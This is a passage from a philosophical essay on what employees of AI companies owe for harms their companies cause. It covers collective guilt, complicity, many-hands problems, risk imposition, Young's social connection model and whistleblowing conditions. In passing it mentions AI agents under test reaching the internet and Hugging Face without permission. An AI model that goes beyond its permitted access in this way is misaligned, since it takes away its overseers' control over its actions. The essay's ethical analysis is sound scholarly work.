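Collins also considers an objection, based on work by the political philosophers Anna Stilz and Avia Pasternak, that citizens who support the state's broad aims may not be able to dissociate themselves from its wrongs by signing petitions against them. She replies that a citizen can consistently want democratic government and reject a particular injustice that democracy didn't require. An engineer can likewise want to build very capable AI and reject what happened at Hugging Face, though the engineer's disavowal would be less convincing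 after a spring spent demanding faster tests.

### Owning a harm without being to blame

Three other philosophers ask something of people who are not at fault, without blaming them for the harm. Kiener's example of the lorry driver who kills a child comes from Bernard Williams's 1976 essay "Moral Luck", which uses it to describe what Williams called agent-regret. Anyone who hears about the accident may regret that it happened, but the driver regrets that *he* did it, and feels differently even from a passenger in the cab. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too readily.

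Williams thought that people could feel agent-regret only about their own actions or, at most, about actions in which they regard themselves as participants. An engineer who thinks of the medical model as something "we" made could feel it about what happened to the patients, while a stranger who reads the same news could not. But a colleague who thinks of her work as maintaining servers might not feel it, and nothing in Williams's description shows that she is mistaken.

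Susan Wolf makes ownership a matter of character. In "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001), she compares two equally careless drivers, only one of whom hits a child. Others have no good reason to blame that driver more than the one who got home safely, but something would be wrong with him if he felt no worse. Wolf thinks he would lack an unnamed virtue, which involves taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences without drawing the boundary of that responsibility as narrowly as possible. She compares this virtue with generosity, which leads people to give more than they strictly owe. Her theory is compatible with the fault principle, and Sepinwall's *Faultless Guilt* (2016) lists the essay among works of moral theory that accept that principle.

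An engineer with this virtue would find out what happened to the patients and help if she could, rather than say that another department was responsible. But if the virtue resembles generosity, the patients aren't entitled to her help. Wolf is also writing mainly about the results of a person's own conduct. To apply the virtue to a test that somebody else waived, the engineer has to think of the company's conduct as partly hers, and people may reasonably disagree about whether she should.

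David Enoch addresses this in a 2012 paper on being responsible and taking responsibility. He calls himself "an individualist about moral responsibility" in a passage that Sepinwall quotes. In his view, being related to a wrongdoer is not enough to make a person responsible for the wrong, but she may have a duty to *take* responsibility, and she becomes responsible by doing so. Similarly, I may be obliged to promise my sick neighbour that I'll feed his cat, but until I promise, I haven't broken my word by staying at home.

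Enoch uses this idea for things at the edge of a person's agency, which he calls its penumbra. They include the unlucky results of what she does, and the actions of her children and her country. Sepinwall, by contrast, thinks that we should sometimes blame parents for their children's wrongs even if they brought them up well. Enoch's view fits better with how people treat such parents. When a boy breaks a neighbour's window, his mother may have done nothing wrong, but she would behave badly if she closed the door and said it had nothing to do with her.

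A company that someone has worked for wholeheartedly for several years is plausibly in the penumbra too, which would explain how the engineer can owe something to the patients without being guilty of anything. The view also helps to identify empty declarations, since taking responsibility requires being ready to explain what happened, to apologise for the company's part in it, and perhaps to bear some of the cost. A chief executive who says that everyone at the company takes responsibility can't do this for the engineer, any more than he can make her promises for her. Enoch's view is weakest on when the duty arises. It needs some measure of how close a person must be to the wrong, and an engineer's closeness to her company is less obvious than a mother's to her son.

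### "We did wrong" and "I did wrong"

After the patients were injured, the chief executive's message that "we all failed" could mean that each employee failed, or that the company's people failed in what they were doing together. Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, uses this ambiguity to separate collective guilt from personal guilt. If we did something horrible together, it follows neither that I am to blame nor that I am innocent. Whether I am to blame depends on my relationship to what we did.

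People act together, in Gilbert's sense, when they have a joint commitment to pursue a goal as a body. In her example, Jim and Jack set fire to a dry valley. Jim proposes it, Jack agrees, and neither can then cancel the commitment alone. If Jim also lets Jack decide where they go next, Jack's later decisions commit them both. Gilbert thinks members of a large population can be jointly committed in the same way even if most of them have never met, provided that they openly show they are ready to be committed and everyone knows it. People can also join a commitment that already exists.

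Employees who accept their managers' authority to decide what the company does may be committed in this way. If they are, the engineer can truthfully say "we released an unsafe model" even though she was asleep when the manager waived the test. In saying so she admits to a collective wrong, but investigators still have to find out what she read in the log and what the manager signed. If she only exchanges work for pay, however, "they released it" would be more accurate. Staff who talk about "our model" and "our mission" make it harder to describe their position as only that exchange.

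Joint commitment also gives members claims on one another. If Beth and Mary are out on a walk together and Mary starts drawing ahead, Beth has a standing to tell her to slow down that a passer-by lacks. If safety testing is part of how the company has agreed to release its models, the engineer can demand that the release manager run the test, because the manager owes it to his colleagues. The patients have a much stronger complaint against him, but it doesn't depend on membership.

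### A membership that one can leave

Arendt would object to basing these duties on a job, because responsibility in her sense requires a membership that people can't dissolve. She contrasted such a membership with a business partnership, which a partner can dissolve when he likes. In an interview with Günter Gaus, she also distinguished groups people are born into from those they join because of common interests, and an AI company is plainly the second kind.

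Her condition fits the responsibility she had in mind. Citizens have to live with what their government does whether or not they voted for it, and on Herzog's reading someone who voted for the government is no more responsible for its policies than a neighbour who voted against it. This responsibility is not blame, so neither can escape it by dissenting. An engineer, by contrast, can resign, and on Sepinwall's and Collins's accounts dissent can greatly change what others may hold against her.

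So Arendt's theory neither supports nor rules out associative responsibility for employees. Some responsibilities come from memberships people can't leave, but voluntary memberships may create responsibilities too, since promises bind people because they made them voluntarily.

The engineer's freedom to quit weakens the idea that she is bound to the company for life, or must answer for whatever it does after she leaves. Gilbert thinks that someone who abandons a joint activity without the others' agreement is normally at fault, but employment contracts let people resign, so colleagues have in effect agreed in advance. The freedom to quit also strengthens the claim on someone who knows what the company has done, could easily find other work, and decides to stay, because her membership is then a choice.

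Her decision to stay may reflect badly on her personally. Sepinwall notes that when people ask how someone could go on belonging to such a group, they are judging that person's own conduct. This judgment is consistent with the fault principle, so it gives no special support to responsibility by membership. But she might have good reasons for staying. If she is the person most likely to get the testing rules changed, nobody should hold her decision against her.

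An employee who stays for good reasons still has a role in a company that has injured people. She still takes part in its reviews, speaks for it and shares in its success, and it is hard to see how she could accept all that and refuse to have anything to do with the injuries. Even a new employee who joins after the release, knowing about the patients, can't treat their injuries as a matter only for those who were there at the time. She is not guilty of the injuries, but she has chosen to work at a company that owes the patients an answer. If her work includes giving part of that answer, she can't decline on the grounds that the injuries happened before she arrived.

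Staying is less of a choice for an employee who has little real freedom to leave. If losing her job would mean losing her visa or her family's health insurance, the fact that she stays is weak evidence of what she accepts. She is closer to Arendt's citizen, who cannot easily withdraw, but she lacks the citizen's right to speak freely about how the institution is run. The employees of a frontier developer who have the strongest duties as members are likely to be well-paid researchers and engineers with other offers, a say in how the company works and enough standing to use it.

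## Harms that are spread thin or come years later

In the hospital case, one manager waived one test and a few patients suffered soon afterwards. The three views disagree about what the infrastructure engineer owes, but they all start from a definite wrong. Many harms from AI systems are less definite. A thousand people may each contribute a little, most of them may leave the company before anyone suffers, and sometimes there is only a risk of injury.

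### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the first of these difficulties its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's policies, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and willed, which is close to the fault principle.

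Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of it. If the reviewers and the designer of the procedure were all blameless, the release that all three reviewers opposed was a void. The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like fragmentation, because different people may be responsible for the training, the monitoring and the response to the alarms, even if nobody is responsible for the whole. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases.

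A patient investigator can sort out fragmented responsibility. Small shares of responsibility are harder to assess, because the investigator may know exactly what an engineer did and still be unable to say that it made a difference to the harm.

### Beans and switches

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they plan another raid, but some have moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one. The villagers go as hungry as before, yet every bandit can say he did no noticeable harm to anybody.

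Glover answers with the principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. If it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each person who commits one has caused a hundredth of it. Each bandit has therefore done as much harm as when he took a whole lunch.

The principle doesn't apply to an election. A candidate with 999 votes against 1,000 still loses, and an extra vote for a candidate who is far behind doesn't change the result. Work at AI companies includes both kinds of case. An engineer who makes a chatbot very slightly more inclined to agree with its millions of users resembles a bandit taking beans. Releasing the medical model is more like an election, because the company either releases it or doesn't.

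In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a thousand torturers who each used to turn a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. No single torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, but the victims suffer just as much as before. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as he used to.

One explanation of why each torturer acts wrongly is that he adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people. Parfit is inclined to accept this, but many people doubt that a pain can get worse if the victim can't feel the difference. He therefore prefers an explanation that avoids the dispute. On this explanation, an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, at least when each person knows the facts and believes that enough others will act.

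Parfit tests this by imagining a morning when only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would produce. The lone torturer presses his button, with the usual imperceptible effect. Parfit suspects that the lone torturer acts wrongly but knows many people who disagree. If they are right, the ordinary torturer's act is wrong because he acts with the others.

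Parfit defines the responsible group as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Membership depends on what people did, not on who employs them. If two people shoot me at once and either shot would have killed me, both belong to the group. Fred Astaire doesn't, even though I would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

The definition is hard to apply when there are more people than the job needs. Parfit imagines five people standing on a platform to save trapped miners when four would have been enough. Any four would do, so there is no single smallest group. A model that took 1,000 engineers might have needed only 600, and nobody could say which 600. In such cases Parfit looks at what people knew or had reason to believe. An engineer who had good reason to think her work was part of what the company needed isn't excused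 if she later learns that it had staff to spare.

The complicity principle is best suited to shares this small. Kutz designed his theory to cover the airmen who bombed Dresden, none of whom individually made a difference to the burning of the city. Parfit reaches a similar result without requiring an intention to take part. The fault principle can also cover such small shares if knowingly joining a harmful set of acts counts as a fault. But its defenders then can't measure blame by the difference each person made, which is awkward for Narveson, who wants to apportion blame by contribution.

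### What one refusal is worth

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, seem to have no objection to one person's act if it changes nothing. Kagan (2011) replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* that a small chance of making a big difference is usually enough to condemn the act.

His main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another 25 each time he has sold 25. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect, meaning the size of the effect multiplied by its probability, is one chicken. More generally, if *n* people act and one of them will trigger a harm *B*, each has a 1/*n* chance of triggering it, and the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*. The act is wrong if its expected harm is greater than the good it does.

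Suppose 1,000 engineers are working on a model whose release would cause 5,000 units of harm, where a unit might be one day in hospital. The company will cancel the release if at least 200 of them refuse to work on it. One engineer has no idea how many of her 999 colleagues will refuse, so she treats every number from 0 to 999 as equally likely. Her refusal changes the decision only if exactly 199 others refuse, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Her refusal therefore prevents an expected 5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 units of harm. This equals the average share of the harm, which is 5,000 units divided among 1,000 engineers.

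On this calculation, the engineer can't treat her part as nothing, and she should refuse to work on the model if her work does less than 5 units of good.

Kagan refines this point with an example in which 67 people buy chickens on a given day. The butcher orders two more crates, but he would have ordered two if only 66 people had come, so none of the 67 made a difference, not even the shopper who bought the fiftieth chicken. The same may be true of the letter in which more than 700 OpenAI employees demanded Sam Altman's return. If the board would have given way to 500 signatures, no single signature changed the outcome, although the early signatories couldn't have known this.

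Kagan also admits an exception. If reliable informants told a shopper that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, her purchase would do no harm, and a consequentialist couldn't condemn it. He thinks such information is rare.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that buying one more product often has almost no expected effect on how many are made. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If sales ever exceeded 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the following month, so one sale at that threshold would lead to 5,000 more shirts. For the expected effect of a sale to be one extra shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the increase. Given Richard's sales figures, the chance is far smaller. Supply chains have slack at every stage, and Budolfson thinks that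 even a modest amount, if it is reliable, makes one shopper's chance of changing anything almost zero.

Kagan's 1/*n* is therefore right only for someone who knows nothing about how far away the tipping point is. Employees usually know something, because they can guess how their colleagues feel and they know that managers can move staff between projects or put off less urgent work. The table changes only what the engineer knows about her colleagues, and the company still cancels the release at 200 refusals.

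| What she believes about her 999 colleagues | Chance that her refusal is decisive | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of refusals is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 5 units |
| Almost certainly fewer than 50 will refuse, with a one-in-a-million chance of exactly 199 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 units |
| Between 150 and 249 will refuse, each number equally likely | 1 in 100 | 50 units |

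The second row is Budolfson's case, and it probably describes most engineers at most companies in an ordinary week. In the third row, staff are already close to forcing a change, so an engineer's expected difference is ten times her average share. She therefore can't use the argument as an excuse to do nothing without first finding out what her colleagues think.

The table also treats their decisions as fixed. Glover points out that some acts change how many other people do the same, an effect he calls a spiral. Votes for a small party at one election, for example, encourage people to vote for it at the next. The first engineer to refuse openly may change nothing by herself but make it easier for ten others to refuse, and the calculation has to include them.

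Budolfson's objection is weaker when there are many tipping points. A release depends on one decision, but whether young people find work depends on decisions at thousands of firms. Suppose 10,000 firms are each considering hiring a junior programmer, and an improvement to an AI tool changes the decision at one firm in 2,000. Five people don't get an offer, and nobody will ever know who they are. Budolfson could reply that firms have slack too, because they set hiring budgets once a year and ignore small changes in their tools. This might reduce the number a good deal, but with so many firms it is less likely to reduce it to almost nothing.

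He also thinks his objection threatens some claims about complicity. If one purchase doesn't affect a factory farm's revenue, it is hard to say that the shopper supports the farm. An employee can't use this defence as easily, because she does some of the work herself. If her code is in the model, she contributed to it, even if the company would have released much the same model without her. If her refusal would change nothing, Kagan's argument fails, but she may still be complicit.

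### Leavers and joiners

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees when it releases a model in 2026. Each year, one in five of those who remain leaves, and by 2031 the company has grown to 4,000 employees. That year, doctors discover that the model has been giving harmful advice about a rare disease since its release. Only about 330 of the original employees are still there, or roughly 8% of the staff.

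The company can still be responsible. David Cooper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a collective can exist with varying members because no particular set of individuals is necessary for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meir Dan-Cohen calls this the "temporal independence" of organisations, since they can operate for longer than any of their members. But these arguments concern the company's responsibility and don't settle what any of the 4,000 people now working there owe.

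Employees who leave a company are still at fault for harm they caused there. Parfit mentions someone who gives another person a dose of radiation that causes cancer many years later. The victim may never learn the cause, but the harm is as serious as if it had come the next day. Similarly, if a manager skipped the test for rare diseases in 2026 and left in 2027, he is as much at fault in 2031 as if he had stayed. He can no longer correct the model or read the company's records, so he can't owe those things, but he can still explain what he did and why.

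An employee who leaves the company has some duties to meet before she goes. An engineer who knows that the model does badly on rare diseases should tell whoever takes over her work. If she leaves without doing so, she is herself at fault, and her silence is part of the cause of any injuries that a warning would have prevented.

An employee who did nothing wrong and has since left the company is a harder case for the membership view. On Collins's account, employees disavow the company's wrong by acting in their roles, and someone who has left has no role. An engineer who resigned after five years, a week before news of the harm broke, would then owe nothing as a member, while a recruiter who started a week after the news might owe something. This difference has some justification, because only current staff can speak for the company. But it would be strange for the engineer to feel no more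 concerned by the injuries than a stranger would. Enoch's idea of taking responsibility for things at the edge of one's agency explains this better, since the years she spent on the company's products remain part of her life after she leaves.

An employee can't be complicit in something that ended before she joined the company, because she contributed nothing to it. But the model is still giving wrong advice about the rare disease. Each wrong answer it gives in 2031 is a new event, and employees who keep the service running contribute to it whether they joined in 2026 or last month. Once they know about the fault, or ought to know, they can be guilty in the ordinary way.

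What new employees owe depends partly on whether the company can withdraw the system. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, and new employees may have some influence over that decision. If it published the model for anyone to download, copies will remain in use whatever the company does. New employees are then in a position closer to that of someone who joins a chemical firm ten years after it polluted a river, and who did not cause the pollution and cannot stop it.

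The fault principle and complicity still apply to employees who have left, because people remain responsible for what they did. Neither gives much reason to think that someone who joins after the company has stopped doing harm owes anything. Membership gives more reason, but only because she has taken on a role that now includes the company's past.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

A long delay also makes harm harder to foresee. In 2026 nobody can say who will use a model in 2031 or what other systems they will connect it to. An employee can be at fault without being able to foresee a particular victim, but the kind of harm they could foresee must be fairly specific. Everybody can foresee that AI will hurt someone somehow, just as cars will. If that were enough for fault, all work on any powerful technology would be negligent.

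A reasonable test is whether the description of a harm is precise enough to suggest a precaution. "Agents under test may reach the internet without permission" passes, because testers can block the route and watch the traffic. "Safeguards may weaken in long conversations" also passes, because a team can test long conversations before release. "Young people may find fewer first jobs" suggests steps for a government and perhaps a few for a chief executive. It suggests hardly any for an engineer who improves one part of a programming tool, so she can foresee the harm without being at fault for failing to prevent it.

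Even this test misses some harms. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a care home where robots help residents stand up. The robots adapt to each person's preferences, and their makers developed them with physical therapists. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and injure his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw the injury, and it may not have involved any negligence.

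Porter traces responsibility to the people who delegated the task to the robot, including whoever decided on the spot to use it and those who designed it, set its limits and approved it for that purpose. The injury is attributable to them even though they had no control over the robot at that moment. They are also to blame if, in their earlier decision, they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or exposed people to a risk that the purpose didn't justify. Helping frail people to stand is a good purpose, but if the same robot were used to entertain visitors, which is not, its makers could on Porter's account be blameworthy for an injury that nobody predicted.

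This account mostly extends the fault principle, moving the fault back from the accident to an earlier decision that people did control. Its limits also suit the present question, because it covers only people who delegated something to the medical model. That includes those who designed and approved the model but excludes the recruiter and the office IT worker.

Sepinwall would go further and blame a committed executive for a crime he couldn't have foreseen. But if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury and the purpose justified the risk, the company has done no wrong, so neither her theory nor Collins's applies.

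### Harm that has not happened

Catastrophic risk is the hardest case for the membership view. The view starts from a wrong already done, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Employees therefore have nothing to answer for as members unless the company has already wronged somebody by creating the risk.

There is a good case that a company can wrong people by exposing them to a risk, even if the harm never happens. If a man holds a revolver with one loaded chamber to a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger, he wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out. It is hard to explain why. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm, and the stranger wakes up as well off as before. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), replies that risks take away safe options. If somebody buries a mine under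 one of the paths I use to get home, I have one fewer safe way home, whether or not I ever step on it.

Either of them can accept that pulling the trigger is wrong, because an act can be wrong without harming anyone. For employees, the more important difficulty is that almost everything people do imposes some risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft occasionally crash into houses. So imposing a risk can be wrong only if the risk is unjustified, which depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what precautions people have taken, who benefits, and whether those in danger have accepted the risk or had any say in it. Drivers can argue that most people both impose the risks of driving and benefit from it. But a frontier developer also puts at risk many people who don't use its products and had no say in the decision.

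A very low probability is not enough reason to ignore a harm. Parfit considers nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each of many components in many reactors has such a chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the engineers will soon have taken the risk a million times. A single component that might kill a million people also deserves more attention than one that might kill one person. Suppose that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. If one engineer's refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the release, its expected value is a tenth of a life, the same as sparing a stranger a 1 in 10 chance of death. Budolfson's warning still applies to the 1 in 1,000 figure, which might be far too high.

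Nobody knows the other figure either, so two careful employees can disagree about whether the same release wrongs anyone. The fault principle still applies, because fault depends on whether each of them examined the evidence fairly and whether a reasonable person could accept the risk she helped impose. A researcher who believes the risk is grave and unjustified but keeps increasing it for the salary is at fault today whether or not a catastrophe follows, just as a drunk driver is at fault even if he gets home safely. Similarly, if imposing the risk is itself the wrong, an employee can be complicit in it without a catastrophe.

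The membership view holds only in part. If a company runs dangerous tests without proper containment, it acts wrongly at that moment, and its staff can disavow the tests before anyone suffers. OpenAI's staff could have done this in early July 2026, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But members can't inherit a wrong whose existence depends on an estimate that nobody can settle. An employee who tells her colleagues that they all share responsibility for endangering humanity first has to convince them that they are endangering it unjustifiably, which is an argument about conduct rather than membership.

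### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, developed a theory of harms with no clear culprit. Her main example was the sweatshop. Shoppers want cheap clothes, brands press their suppliers on price, factory owners cut wages to win orders, and governments of poor countries fear losing the work. Each may act legally and for ordinary reasons, but together they keep garment workers in misery, a pattern Young called structural injustice.

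*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies the theory to AI. Buddeberg explains that Young thought the usual search for someone liable lets people make three excuses. They can say that they didn't know enough, blame the organisation they work for, or claim that competition left them powerless. Employees of AI companies use all three. Young wanted to keep liability for cases like that of a factory owner who locks the fire exits, and to add a second model in which everyone whose actions help to produce an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it.

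This social connection model is mainly forward-looking. It doesn't blame people for their past part in the structure, and they can meet their responsibility only by acting with others. Young borrowed the contrast between guilt and responsibility from Arendt but thought it a mistake to base responsibility merely on belonging to a political community. In Young's model, people bear responsibility for an injustice because of what they do. If the loss of entry-level jobs is an injustice, contractors, chip suppliers and firms that replace junior staff with AI tools would share responsibility for it with the employees of AI companies.

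Because so many people share the responsibility, Young offered four parameters to help each of them decide what to do:

- **Power.** People should concentrate on what they can influence. A research director can change what a tool does or who gets it first, while a junior engineer may only be able to raise the question.
- **Privilege.** Those who gain from the structure have more responsibility, partly because they can change their habits without serious hardship. An engineer whose shares have made her rich can afford to give up some time or money.
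- **Interest.** Young thought that victims also share responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change and often understand the problem best. Graduates who can't find a first job might have to organise. This sounds harsh, but in this model responsibility carries no blame.
- **Collective ability.** Some people already belong to organised groups that can act, such as unions, professional associations or groups of shareholders. Staff who can arrange a letter with hundreds of signatures in a few days have a good deal of collective ability.

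Young's parameters handle the difficulties described above fairly well. They don't require anyone to trace a particular harm to a particular person's contribution or identify who built the system. A new employee's responsibility depends on her power and privilege, and a former employee's depends on whatever influence she still has. The model fits catastrophic risk less well, because Young was writing about injustices that people already suffer. It can still apply if it is itself unjust to let a few companies decide what dangers everyone else must live with.

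Buddeberg thinks Young's approach needs a wider discussion around it. She draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all human beings share responsibility for discovering common problems, discussing them and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. This idea is useful for diffuse harms, which often continue because nobody is assigned to address them. If no team at an AI company is responsible for studying how its products affect young workers, an employee could reasonably ask who should be. But a responsibility shared by all human beings gives that employee little guidance on how much of her week to spend on it.

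Martha Nussbaum raised the best-known objection to Young's model in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. Suppose an engineer in 2026 shares responsibility for working with her colleagues on the effects of their tool. She has time, money and influence, and does nothing. Under Young's model, in 2027 she has a responsibility to act from then on. If she again does nothing, the same is true in 2028. Because her responsibility always concerns the future, she is never to blame for having neglected it. Nussbaum thought that a person who fails to take up such a responsibility is guilty of that failure.

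Young allowed others to criticise people who do too little, but she distinguished criticism from blame. She worried that blame makes people defensive and sets them arguing over who is worst when they need to cooperate. This may be good advice about how to talk to the engineer in 2026, but it doesn't show that the engineer is blameless in 2028. If the engineer had a duty, a fair chance to perform it and no excuse for failing, she is at fault on the ordinary account.

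Nussbaum's correction needs a further step because each person may choose how to meet the responsibility Young describes, which makes it hard to say when the engineer has failed. Someone who gives her spare time to a housing charity may have good reason to leave AI's effect on jobs to others. The failure becomes clear only when the task is specific. If the engineer's colleagues agree to study who loses work because of their tool, and she takes on the payroll data but never looks at it, they can blame her for that without blaming her for any lost jobs.

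## The duty to speak out

An engineer who can do little else about a harm can usually tell somebody what she knows. Suppose the infrastructure engineer had read the failed test log before the company released the medical model. She could have raised her objections with the release manager or his superiors, or taken the log to a regulator or a newspaper. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) treats public disclosure as the choice that raises the most ethical questions.

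Few people would dispute that an employee who believes a release will cause harm should object inside the company. She may have an awkward conversation, but the people who can stop the release get a chance to do so. Taking her objection outside the company is harder to justify, because she bypasses the people she works for and may break a promise to keep their secrets.

Speaking out is what people normally mean by whistleblowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, most definitions describe an insider who goes outside the usual chain of command to reveal non-public information about illegal or immoral conduct, with the aim of solving the problem. One example is Tyler Shultz, who worked for the blood-testing company Theranos and told a state regulator in 2015 that the firm was deceiving people about its products.

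### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George developed the best-known test while writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the test in De George's own words. An engineer *may* go public about a dangerous product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
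2. she has told her superiors about her concerns;
3. her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She *must* go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong;
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

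De George assumes that an employee owes her employer some loyalty, but that the duty to prevent harm can outweigh it if the harm is great enough. His last two conditions protect the whistleblower. Theranos's lawyers hounded Shultz and his family, who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. De George doesn't think anyone has to accept such losses for a disclosure that will probably achieve nothing.

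### Davis on the whistleblower's own part

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks this theory fits badly with what whistleblowers do. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, Boisjoly warned his managers that cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. They overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. He then told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony is a classic case of whistleblowing, but it came too late to prevent the accident.

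Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that there are too many such cases to dismiss as exceptions. Whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm, some expose wrongs that harm nobody, and many suffer greatly for speaking out. A defender of De George could reply that a false account of the Challenger accident might have led to the next crew's deaths, so Boisjoly did have a harm to prevent. This reply works for Boisjoly's case, but not for that of a whistleblower who had little chance of preventing anything and still seems to have done her duty.

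Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He observes that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (quoted in *Whistleblowing*, Oxford University Press). On his account, an employee must reveal what she learned through her work for an organisation she belongs to voluntarily if she believes that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing 2023) explains that, on such theories, complicity is wrong whatever its consequences. The employee therefore has a reason to speak even if nobody is likely to listen.

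The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that Davis's account covers only people still inside the organisation. The account would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the National Security Agency. Davis could extend his account to some former employees, because a person's past work may keep contributing to a wrong. An engineer who trained the medical model and then left still contributes as long as patients use it.

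Davis can less easily explain why employees who contributed nothing should speak out. A recruiter who overhears two managers agreeing to hide the failed test has had no part in it, but one telephone call from her might save several people. De George can explain why she should make the call. It seems best to treat the two theories as separate grounds for speaking out. An employee may have a duty because she can prevent a harm, because her work contributes to a wrong, or for both reasons.

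### Two bad answers in sixty

Suppose an engineer who helped train the medical model has sixty long conversations with it. In two of them, it recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. She can't reproduce either answer, since the model replies differently each time. The model has passed the company's official tests, which use short conversations, and its release is set for Monday. Her manager tells her that two odd answers prove little, and the safety director agrees.

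On De George's account, she isn't yet permitted to go public, because she hasn't been to the board. If she manages to reach the directors by Monday and they also turn her down, she may go public, provided the danger is real, but she has no duty to. Two bad answers in sixty conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%, so an impartial observer might see either a serious fault or a rare slip. She also can't show that a newspaper story would stop the release.

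Davis asks for less proof, but he requires that the company be doing wrong, and honest disagreement with her about two transcripts isn't wrongdoing. If the director considered the transcripts carefully and thought the risk small, Davis's condition isn't met. But if he refused a two-day test of long conversations because it would delay the launch, he is risking patients' safety, and her work on the model contributes to that. She may then have to speak out, even though she couldn't persuade an impartial observer that the model is dangerous.

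The evidence condition is difficult to meet for any harm that hasn't happened yet. Before a release, the evidence consists of test results and predictions, which competent people interpret differently. An injured patient is the most convincing evidence, but nobody can prevent an injury that has already happened, so De George's fifth condition isn't met for that injury. An employee may never be able to prove the danger and prevent it at the same time. Ford's engineers could crash a car into a Pinto and photograph the fire, but no comparable experiment could show that a future AI system will escape human control.

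The problem is less severe if the engineer documents what the company did and leaves open how dangerous the model is. She can't prove that patients will die, but an email in which the director refuses the test would convince almost anybody that he refused it.

The standard of evidence should also depend on the audience, because a false alarm does more damage in a newspaper than in a regulator's office. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the release would do 1,000 units of harm, and an 80% chance that the model is safe enough. Speaking out is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm from a false alarm. These figures and those below are invented.

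| Audience | Chance of preventing the harm if she is right | Cost of a false alarm | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 10% | 1 unit | 20 units | 0.8 units |
| A regulator | 30% | 20 units | 60 units | 16 units |
| A newspaper | 40% | 150 units | 80 units | 120 units |

On these figures, she should tell the board and the regulator but not the newspaper. Going to the newspaper becomes worthwhile once she is more than about 27% sure, which is well short of proof.

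But when the possible harm is enormous, the calculation supports disclosure even if the harm is very unlikely. If the release might do a million units of harm, a 1 in 2,000 chance would justify going to the newspaper. Anyone who thought a catastrophe remotely possible could then justify publishing almost anything. De George's demand for evidence that would convince an outsider is too strict as a condition for speaking at all, but it is a sensible safeguard against this kind of reasoning.

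### The ACM and NSPE codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society for people who work in computing, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Its members must report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders don't act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but members should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can themselves do harm. If nobody can reliably predict a machine learning system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently, or they shouldn't deploy it.

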